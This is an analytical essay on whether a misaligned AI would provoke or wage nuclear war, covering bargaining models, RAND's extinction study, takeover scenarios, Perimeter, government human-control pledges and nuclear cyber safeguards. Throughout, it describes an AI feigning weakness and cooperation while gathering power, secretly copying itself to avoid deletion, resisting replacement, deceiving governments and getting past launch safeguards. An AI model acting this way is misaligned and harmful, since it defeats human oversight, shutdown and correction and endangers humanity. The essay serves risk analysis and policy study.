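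The bargaining model shows why this could help. Suppose war would destroy future trade worth 0.2 to each side, raising each side's loss from war from 0.1 to 0.3. When *p* reaches 0.95, the AI would settle for as little as 0.65, leaving humans up to 0.35. Humans would get only 0.1 from war today, so they would no longer have to attack to avoid a worse outcome later. They would still depend on the AI not to bargain too hard, because by then they would be so weak that they would have to accept almost any offer.

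Fearon's example of two gunslingers is a reason not to rely on repeated dealings to prevent a fight. Each would rather live in peace than face a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Trade changes this only if each gunslinger is worth more to the other alive. For trade to deter an AI, humans must keep producing something it can't get more efficiently by taking their land and electricity and doing the work itself.

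Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at every job, its time may be so valuable that it gains by leaving the less valuable jobs to them. The argument is sound for trading partners who respect each other's property, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, or that a much stronger partner will keep trading when it could take what it wants.

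Trade would also make the AI richer, and it could become stronger by buying more computing power. This could speed up the shift in power that makes war tempting. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its rights to gain power, but they expect the incentive to keep trading to outweigh that danger wherever the rights have any effect. That may be true for an AI that still needs human customers and courts. Humans would also have to convince the AI that a future legislature wouldn't cancel its rights and confiscate its property. Salib and Goldstein raise a similar objection to a right not to be shut down.

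### What changes with superintelligence

Both proposals concern AI that would take a real risk by fighting. Goldstein says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans who step on anthills, and Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity. They add that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be such a system, since it might still find people useful.

Suppose the AI could win almost any war and lose almost nothing by fighting, with *p* at 0.99 and *a* at 0.01. It would accept nothing below 0.98, leaving humans at most 0.02. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would be close to surrender, and the AI could take over on those terms without any fighting. The AI would also have little reason to prefer the bargain, since avoiding war would save it only 0.01. Whether it spared people might then depend on whether they were useful to it or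 in its way, which the model can't determine.

The cost *a* is relative to the value of the prize. Fearon defines the costs of war this way for states, so a government with little to gain has a high cost even if it expects light damage. A superintelligence that wanted every available resource for a single project might consider the loss of half its data centres minor. One that wanted only to keep a few computers running would have little to gain from conquering anybody.

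In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one contributor argues that a single, sufficiently powerful agent that cared nothing for human welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. The contributor finds the outcome hard to predict if the AI cared somewhat, or if there were many AIs that didn't act as one. The opposing view is that AIs would compromise because war usually brings greater losses than a deal. This argument is strongest for AIs that humans could seriously hurt, and it gets weaker as the AI gets more powerful.

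A superintelligence also might not start out with overwhelming power, and while it was still vulnerable, it would often do better to wait. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.5 to the AI now and 0.85 after its power has grown. Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that its owners replace it, an outcome it values at zero. If the growth takes two years, the AI has a 64% chance of lasting that long, so waiting is worth 0.54, slightly more than fighting now. If the growth takes three years, waiting is worth only about 0.44, which is less than fighting now.

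Waiting works best if humans don't know the AI is waiting. Humans in the bargaining model attack because they see the AI's power rising, so the AI has a reason to seem weaker and more cooperative than it is. If it succeeds, humans have no reason to strike first, so the AI doesn't need to preempt them. That makes an early war less likely, but it also makes a long peace poor evidence of the AI's intentions.

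An AI that expected its owners to delete it next week, or expected a rival AI to overtake it, would gain less by waiting. Even then, it would have reason to choose war only if it had no easier way out, such as copying itself elsewhere.

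## Would a nuclear war serve the aims of such an AI?

An AI that expects to be deleted next week has little to lose, but it would still have reason to start a war only if war served its goals better than the alternatives, and for many goals it wouldn't. A nuclear war would be about the worst possible outcome for an AI whose job was preventing power cuts, because it would destroy power stations and power lines. An AI built to prove theorems might not care about blackouts in general, but its own computers would lose power too.

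### What the AI would lose

A large AI system runs in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, delivered through large transformers that can take years to replace. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML in turn depends on suppliers in many other countries. People work at every stage. Technicians swap failed parts, crews repair power lines, and drivers bring diesel for backup generators, which usually have enough fuel for a few days.

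A nuclear war would break this chain in several places at once. Even places far from the explosions would suffer, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. It warns that a local shock could spread through supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand might feed itself after such a war, and assumes as its worst case that all the country's trade stops. New Zealand grows a great deal of food, but no country can make advanced chips without imports.

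Some computers would survive, perhaps in a country that no missile had hit or at a site with its own power supply. But nobody would be making new chips, so the AI would lose computing power each time one failed. If its goal took decades to achieve, its computing power would shrink over that time, when without the war it would have grown.

Skynet's plan in *Terminator 2* is flawed because it relies on Russian missiles to kill its operators, and those missiles would also endanger its own computers, which are presumably in the same country. An AI that provoked a war by deceiving governments would have even less control over the damage, since generals on both sides would follow their own targeting plans.

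These consequences give a capable AI a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, and in the bargaining model they would count as large losses from fighting. They would not deter an AI that misjudged them, or one whose goal was destruction itself, perhaps because a person had given it that goal.

### An AI that can repair itself, or is about to be switched off

The AI's dependence on people might be temporary. If robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI that controlled them could keep operating after losing every human worker. No AI today can run these industries without people. Some AIs might need much less, such as a sheltered building, a power source and a large stock of spare chips.

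But a nuclear war could still destroy factories run by robots. An AI that already ran a robot economy would also have much less need for a war, because it would control most of what it could gain by winning one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how self-repair and the threat of deletion together affect whether an AI would prefer war. Let complete success be worth 1 to the AI and deletion be worth 0. Suppose the AI depends on people, has a 10% chance of surviving a nuclear war, and could achieve only a tenth of its goal if it survived. War is then worth 0.01, so the AI would prefer it to peace only if its chance of succeeding in peacetime fell below 1%. Now suppose the AI can repair itself, has a 60% chance of surviving, and could still achieve half its goal. War is then worth 0.3, so the AI would prefer it if it thought its chance of being deleted in peacetime was above 70%.

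An AI might prefer war to waiting if it could repair itself afterwards and risked being deleted in peacetime. Even then, it would do better to copy itself secretly to another data centre if that had a 40% chance of working.

A rival AI could create the same pressure as an impatient owner. If a competitor with different goals were about to gain control of the world's computing power, an AI might prefer a war that wrecked both their data centres to certain defeat. It would have to believe it would recover faster than its rival and that no deal was possible. The rival would also have to be housed somewhere the war would reach.

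### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

An AI might want a war because people were in its way. How well a war would serve that purpose depends on how many people it killed, and the highest estimates assume a nuclear winter. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the upper atmosphere. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rises above the weather can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight and makes the ground below colder, darker and drier, so crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Radioactive fallout is a separate danger and doesn't contribute to the cooling.

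In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare a war between India and Pakistan that produces 5 million tonnes of soot with one between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million. They cite estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of direct deaths, with 260 million to 5.3 billion people short of food two years after the war. They study damage to the ozone layer, which they expect to cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after the smaller war, a tiny number compared with the number of people short of food.

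Lili Xia, one of these researchers, led the best-known famine study, published in 2022. It estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people if it put much more than 5 million tonnes of soot into the air, and that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, contrasts those figures with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with less severe results.

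Scientists broadly agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree mostly about how much would get there, which depends on how much of a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, how much of the smoke would be black carbon, and how much of it rain would remove on the way up. The National Academies committee found the largest uncertainties in these questions about fire and smoke, and in how people, markets and governments would respond. It did no modelling of its own and gave no estimate of deaths. It also thought that some earlier studies assumed too large a war. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and it thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

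The scientists also divide by employer. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. He thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. They do have that interest, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

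Starting a nuclear war would be unattractive to such an AI whether the cooling that followed was mild or severe. In both cases, the explosions would destroy much of its infrastructure. Mild cooling would leave billions of people alive to oppose the AI, while severe cooling would cause a famine that killed many of the people who maintain its power supply, including those in countries that no missile hit.

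### RAND's study of extinction

Even the worst of these estimates leaves about 3 billion people alive, roughly the world's population in 1960. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report published in May 2025, examines the gap between that outcome and extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

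The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

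RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers an AI that controls all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states, and concludes that it would probably still fail to kill everyone. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

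Extinction is harder to cause than catastrophe because a small number of survivors is enough to prevent it. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Something that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. The last survivors would also be the hardest to find, since they would be on islands, in remote valleys or in hiding. An AI would have to go after them once the war had wrecked the transport, factories and communications it might have used.

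RAND lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of these methods. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved (such as missiles or chemical plants), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating with no people to maintain it. The team thought an attempt would fail if any one of these were missing.

The last requirement is especially hard to meet for an AI that starts with a nuclear war, because the war destroys what the AI needs to carry out the rest of its plan. An AI-made pandemic raises the same problem. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

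The report also considers how an AI might bring about nuclear use. A government could deliberately give it a role in launch decisions. The AI could deceive the people who decide, either with political messages that make an enemy seem more dangerous or with false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks. In September 2026, an Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How AI could put humanity at risk*, quoted RAND's view that "at present" strict safeguards prevent AI from causing nuclear use, along with RAND's warning that this could change.

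A bad procurement decision could overturn RAND's conclusion about nuclear safeguards, which depends on what governments connect to their weapons. RAND's other nuclear conclusion, about extinction, would hold even if every safeguard failed, because it depends on the number of warheads and where people live.

Under either conclusion, a nuclear war could still threaten humanity's long-term survival. RAND notes that a much smaller population without a working society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An attacker might also use nuclear weapons to kill the survivors of another kind of attack. RAND could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, and it concluded that greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that wanted everyone dead would therefore have reason to consider other methods before nuclear war.

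### Threats and limited wars

The main objection to the RAND study in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) is that most conquerors don't want everyone dead. An AI that gained lasting control could decide later what to do with people, and take as long as it liked to do it. On this view, RAND should have asked how much force an AI would need to make people give up.

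The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. If a government would hand over power after losing a single city, or after a believable threat to destroy one, an AI could get what it wanted and keep nearly all the power stations and chip factories. Colossus, the computer in the 1970 film, wins this way.

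The objection is right that takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction, but its example is weaker. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell on Rotterdam, and they were there to occupy the country afterwards. German bombing killed around 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, a larger share of the national population than died in Rotterdam, but no German army had landed there and Britain fought on. Even after a surrender, an AI without soldiers or robots would have to rely on people to carry out its orders.

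An AI that made a nuclear threat would also reveal itself. It would lose any advantage it had from people believing it was harmless, and every government would try to switch it off. The threat would work only if switching the AI off wouldn't stop the missiles, or if nobody could find all its copies. A limited nuclear war might also escalate. If one city were destroyed, the country attacked might blame another country and launch its whole arsenal, and the AI would lose its infrastructure.

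A reader commenting on the Observatory's post complained that it moves the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. That is fair to RAND, but it means the study is little help in judging the risk of takeover. Even a reassuring answer about extinction doesn't show whether a threat against one city would work.

### War in published takeover scenarios

Most detailed scenarios of an AI takeover give nuclear war a small role. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that becomes better than its programmers at improving itself, then prepares in secret, behaving cooperatively while it gathers resources. It acts openly only once people can no longer stop it, and perhaps begins by killing them with a new weapon it has already put in place. Bostrom says an AI might instead break into existing weapons systems or manipulate politics, but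 suspects that this would be slower than building its own machines. If the AI were certain that nobody could interfere, it might not attack at all, and people might die because its construction projects had destroyed their habitat.

A nuclear war would hinder the secret phase of this plan because it would put every government on alert and damage the resources the AI was gathering.

Fear of war has a bigger role in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In one of its two endings, American officials have evidence that their most advanced AI is misaligned, but they keep going because they fear China will overtake them. The arms race that follows gives both governments a reason to let AI systems design weapons and run robot factories. The two countries' AIs then negotiate a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor replaces them. People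 expect the successor to keep the peace, but it serves the AIs and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030, once robots can run the economy.

The AIs in this story gain more from the fear of war than they could from war itself, because the fear gets the factories built. A nuclear exchange in 2028 would have destroyed those factories and ruined the plan.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with current methods. It includes a story about an AI named Sable that escapes its developer's control while it still needs human industry. Sable eventually causes a pandemic that kills many people but leaves civilisation working, and the survivors turn to AI and robots to replace the lost workers. Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is only an illustration, since a real superintelligence might use methods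 that nobody has thought of. But Sable's choices follow the same logic about infrastructure, because it weakens people without destroying what it still needs from them.

*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, gives war the largest role. They extend instrumental convergence to weapons, arguing that an AI with almost any goal would want military power, either to fight rivals or to improve its bargaining position. The dangers they describe include nuclear strikes on rival AIs, blackmail with the threat of a global catastrophe, and war between two AIs. Even an AI with benevolent goals might arm itself if it expected a hostile rival. How heavily an AI armed itself would depend on how many rivals it had and how quickly it was pulling ahead of them.

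Turchin and Denkenberger make a persuasive case that an AI would want weapons, but a weaker one that it would use them. Countries keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, because the threat is useful and a war would be ruinous. An AI in a close race with a rival might be less patient, and Turchin and Denkenberger differ most from the other writers on this case. Bostrom's AI has time to prepare because it has no close rival.

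Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), contains eight scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The researchers chose the scenarios for their impact, not their probability, and revised them after 26 interviews. In "The AGI Coup", both the United States and its adversaries lose power. A separate scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", comes under the heading of AI development being halted.

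The agreement between these stories isn't independent evidence, because the later writers had read Bostrom, several of them know each other, and they had to choose a plot that readers could follow. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that arguments for such doomsday scenarios are "sci-fi" and "don't really hold water". Still, the reason these writers give for an AI to avoid nuclear war doesn't depend on the rest of the plot. An AI that needs factories has a reason to keep them standing, whether or not anybody builds an AI that could take them over.

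### How researchers weighed the scenarios

Early surveys of AI experts mostly measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises one from 2012 to 2014, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance at around 20% and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Neither figure is broken down by the form the catastrophe would take.

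For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance what form an AI catastrophe would take, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In one scenario, a single hostile superintelligence quickly became capable of dominating the world. Two others involved a more gradual loss of control to AI systems, and the remaining two were war and the misuse of AI by people.

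War and misuse together received 26% of the probability and "other" received 25%, leaving 49% for the three takeover scenarios. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios as variations on takeover, so the true share for takeover is probably higher.

These percentages apply only if an existential catastrophe from AI happens. Someone who thought such a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening, and who agreed with the averages, would put the combined chance of one caused by war or misuse at 2.6%. The war scenario involved a war between humans that AI developments had made worse, so it is closer to unintended war than to Skynet.

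Clarke and colleagues advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, which may make them better informed but also more worried than other experts. They answered in August 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The scenarios also overlap. A respondent who imagined a superintelligence tricking two countries into nuclear war could have put that under superintelligence, war or "other", so the survey gives no probability for that scenario.

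## Could an AI launch nuclear weapons itself?

An AI that wanted a nuclear war despite everything it would lose would need a way to fire the missiles. Humans could give it control of them, or it could seize control itself. In the Terminator films, the American military gives Skynet control by putting it in charge of strategic defence.

### Would leaders hand over the decision?

P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, argues in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to give an AI control of its nuclear weapons, now or in the future, as the military does in the Terminator films. His main reason is political. Launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office seldom lack confidence in their own judgement. Singer doubts that an elected leader would let an AI choose even a Supreme Court justice, and he expects dictators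 to be even less willing to hand over decisions. A democratic leader who wanted an AI to decide would also have to rebuild a command system that is three generations old and cost billions of dollars, and Singer thinks merely considering it would end that leader's career.

He adds that armed forces have little use for such a machine. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them keep track of a battlefield where the enemy kept moving and hiding its weapons. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI projects that the Chinese military had publicly requested, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The most secret projects might not appear in public requests, but China's leaders also want to use AI to tighten their control over military operations,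 which makes them less likely to delegate nuclear decisions to it.

Singer's technical objections may not hold for as long. He points out that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to cope with false data from enemies, which AI systems have always handled poorly, and that it would have no nuclear wars to learn from. Engineers may solve the problem of false data, and the lack of experience isn't unique to AI, since no living president has fought a nuclear war.

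The political argument is a strong reason to doubt that a leader would ask an AI whether to launch and then obey its answer. But a leader might still delegate the decision because he feared that an enemy would kill him before he could give the order, or because he wanted an enemy to believe that he could no longer back down.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, for launching nuclear weapons if its leaders had been killed. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Somebody first had to activate the system, which then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system transferred launch authority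 to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

On Schwartz and Horowitz's account, the machine determined only who was in charge, and a person decided whether to launch, although the nickname suggests a machine that fires when nobody is left alive to stop it. It is less clear how free that person was to refuse. He would have been cut off from Moscow, with a machine indicating that his country had been hit, and he presumably had orders for that situation.

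It is also unclear what Russia has kept. The commander of its missile forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't check his claim. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that the system may be active in some form.

Perimeter partly supports Singer, because even Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack left the last step to a human. But it also shows that leaders will let a machine transfer their authority if they think nobody could otherwise order retaliation after they were killed. Such a system might make war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real, since an attack that killed him would not prevent retaliation.

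Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. The case for one is that faster or stealthier weapons could destroy a country's command system before anybody had time to respond. Very few scholars support automating nuclear use, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. But Lowther and McGiffin wanted to prevent a nuclear attack, and they did not propose that a president defer to a machine's decision.

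### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a leader who automates nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. They compare nuclear threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it happen and can still steer. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out against a nuclear-armed enemy would probably be suicidal. That danger wouldn't stop a computer with orders to launch unless somebody had programmed it to take the danger into account.

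Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. The earliest, in September 2023, asked 800 members of the public to imagine that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some people read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it, with Russia's AI launching automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

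Compared with people who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the computer thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed Putin's line. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20% versus 10.9%), and they put the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Automation did not significantly increase their support for military spending or for keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons, so the threat had fewer drawbacks for Russia than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

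A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentence about a computer making the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the last experiment, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament each saw both versions in random order. Their answers reversed the pattern from the earlier experiments. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in either case, but their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker. MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented machine.

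The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs amounts to only about ten people, and seeing the two versions together may have encouraged some of them to give different answers. Still, in each experiment, automation gave the threat some advantage, and the MPs are the closest of the three groups to people who might face the decision.

None of the experiments tested whether a leader would give up his own ability to back down, as full automation requires. Between 42% and 47% of people in the first experiment supported crossing Putin's line anyway. If NATO did so, a leader who controlled his own weapons could decide not to fire, but one who had actually handed them to a computer would get a nuclear war. A leader might do better to announce an automated system and secretly keep a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a threat could become more credible even if the enemy only suspects that the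 system is real. Their results are therefore better evidence that a leader would gain by claiming to have automated his weapons than that he would actually automate them.

If a computer following Putin's rule fired because of a faulty sensor, it would start an unintended war. Such a system would also be a valuable target for a misaligned AI. It would remove the officers who normally have to act before a missile can launch, so an AI that broke into it would not need to fool them.

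### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in wording, and hardly any have legal force.

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has the best claim to being law of any American promise on AI and nuclear weapons. It makes it national policy that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checks on whether an order is authentic, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

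Singer overstates section 1638 by citing it among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Congress enacted it as a statement of policy under the heading "Sense of Congress", using the word "should" and attaching no penalty, spending limit or reporting requirement. The section would help someone argue against an automated launch system, but it would not by itself stop a president from ordering one.

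Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, so it isn't legally binding. Singer thinks the two men agreed so easily because neither had ever considered giving up the decision.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control "in some form", according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are North Korea and Israel. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the wording of the promises.

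| State | Where it made the promise | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Russia | Report for the same review | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
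| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
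| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

None of these declarations is legally binding, and the states have not agreed on what human control means. Perimeter would arguably have complied with India's wording and with the Biden-Xi statement, because an official in a bunker made the final decision. The American, British and French promise to keep humans involved in "informing" decisions goes further, because it also covers the steps before a leader chooses. Russia has opposed including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define it. The Arms Control Association found no active talks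 between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly passed in December 2025. The resolution urges that only humans control the systems that command nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state supported it, apparently because they thought its vague language might restrict their military development. Pravda.Ru is not a strong source, and its claim that the resolution "prohibits" an AI from starting a strike can't be legally correct, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. An earlier resolution on military AI in general, 79/239, isn't binding either.

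After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents and to continue talks that the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A channel would let Beijing tell Washington that it wasn't responsible, but Washington might not believe it.

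President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's version, quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

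This makes the Shenzhen understanding weaker than the 2024 statement, even though it covers more. People can read what Biden and Xi affirmed. By late November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would restrict the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to a summary on PolicyRisk. If enacted, the restriction could bind the Pentagon in a way that section 1638 doesn't. But in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain.

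Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Satellites that photograph missile silos can't show what software is running inside a command centre, and an inspector who saw an officer at a desk couldn't tell whether he was making decisions or approving whatever appeared on his screen. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recognises this problem and recommends that states also limit themselves. The wider treaty system is also in poor condition. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI than on other nuclear questions.

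### Breaking in

Promises between governments don't restrain an AI that ignores its own government. To launch nuclear weapons, it would have to get past the safeguards that already exist to stop spies, hackers and disloyal officers.

Isolation is the simplest of these, because an attacker can't use the internet to reach a computer that isn't connected to it. Where a command centre needs data from outside, engineers can use a one-way link, which lets data in but nothing out. Complete isolation is difficult, however, because people have to bring in new software and spare parts. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) warns that hackers could target warheads, missiles, control technology and warning systems. This is a general warning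 about digital equipment, not evidence that anyone has gained control of a launch system.

Codes protect the weapons even if an attacker reaches the network. Intelligence is little help in guessing a random number. If a code had 12 random digits, a superintelligence would have a one in a trillion chance of guessing it on the first try, the same as a child, and a lock that shut down after a few wrong attempts would stop it from trying the rest. An AI would have to steal the code, find a flaw in the device that checks it, or get somebody to reveal it, and intelligence does help with those tasks.

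The last safeguard is that people have to carry out a launch. An AI without a body can't turn a launch key, so it would have to send the missile crews an order that passed their checks. The crews are a strong defence against a computer fault, but a weaker one against a convincing forged order.

These safeguards back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three has a one in a hundred chance of failing against a particular attack. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one attack in a million. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the attacker finds one person who can help it past all three, the chance that they all fail is about a thousand times higher. Shared weaknesses like this are a greater concern with an intelligent attacker than with an accident, because the attacker would look for them.

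A government might also give an AI access to its nuclear systems in order to protect them. In section 1638, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early warning networks. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that AI might search a country's own nuclear command system for vulnerabilities. Both uses could make the system safer, and both would be compatible with most of the promises in the table because neither lets a machine decide to launch. But an AI that searches a network for flaws needs access to it and learns where the flaws are. If the AI was misaligned, a government could give an attacker access while keeping its promise never to delegate a launch. The general in *Terminator 3* made a similar mistake when he activated Skynet to remove a virus.

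### What would stop a superintelligence?

AI systems have become much better at attacking computers. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. None of its earlier models had reached that level. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model qualified as Critical if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

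The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what GPT-6 Astra can do to computer systems in general, and it does not cover nuclear systems specifically. A model could deserve it without being able to reach an isolated launch network, obtain a code or turn a key. GPT-6 Astra is also not a superintelligence. But the rating makes it harder to assume that the quality of the software alone would stop a much more capable successor.

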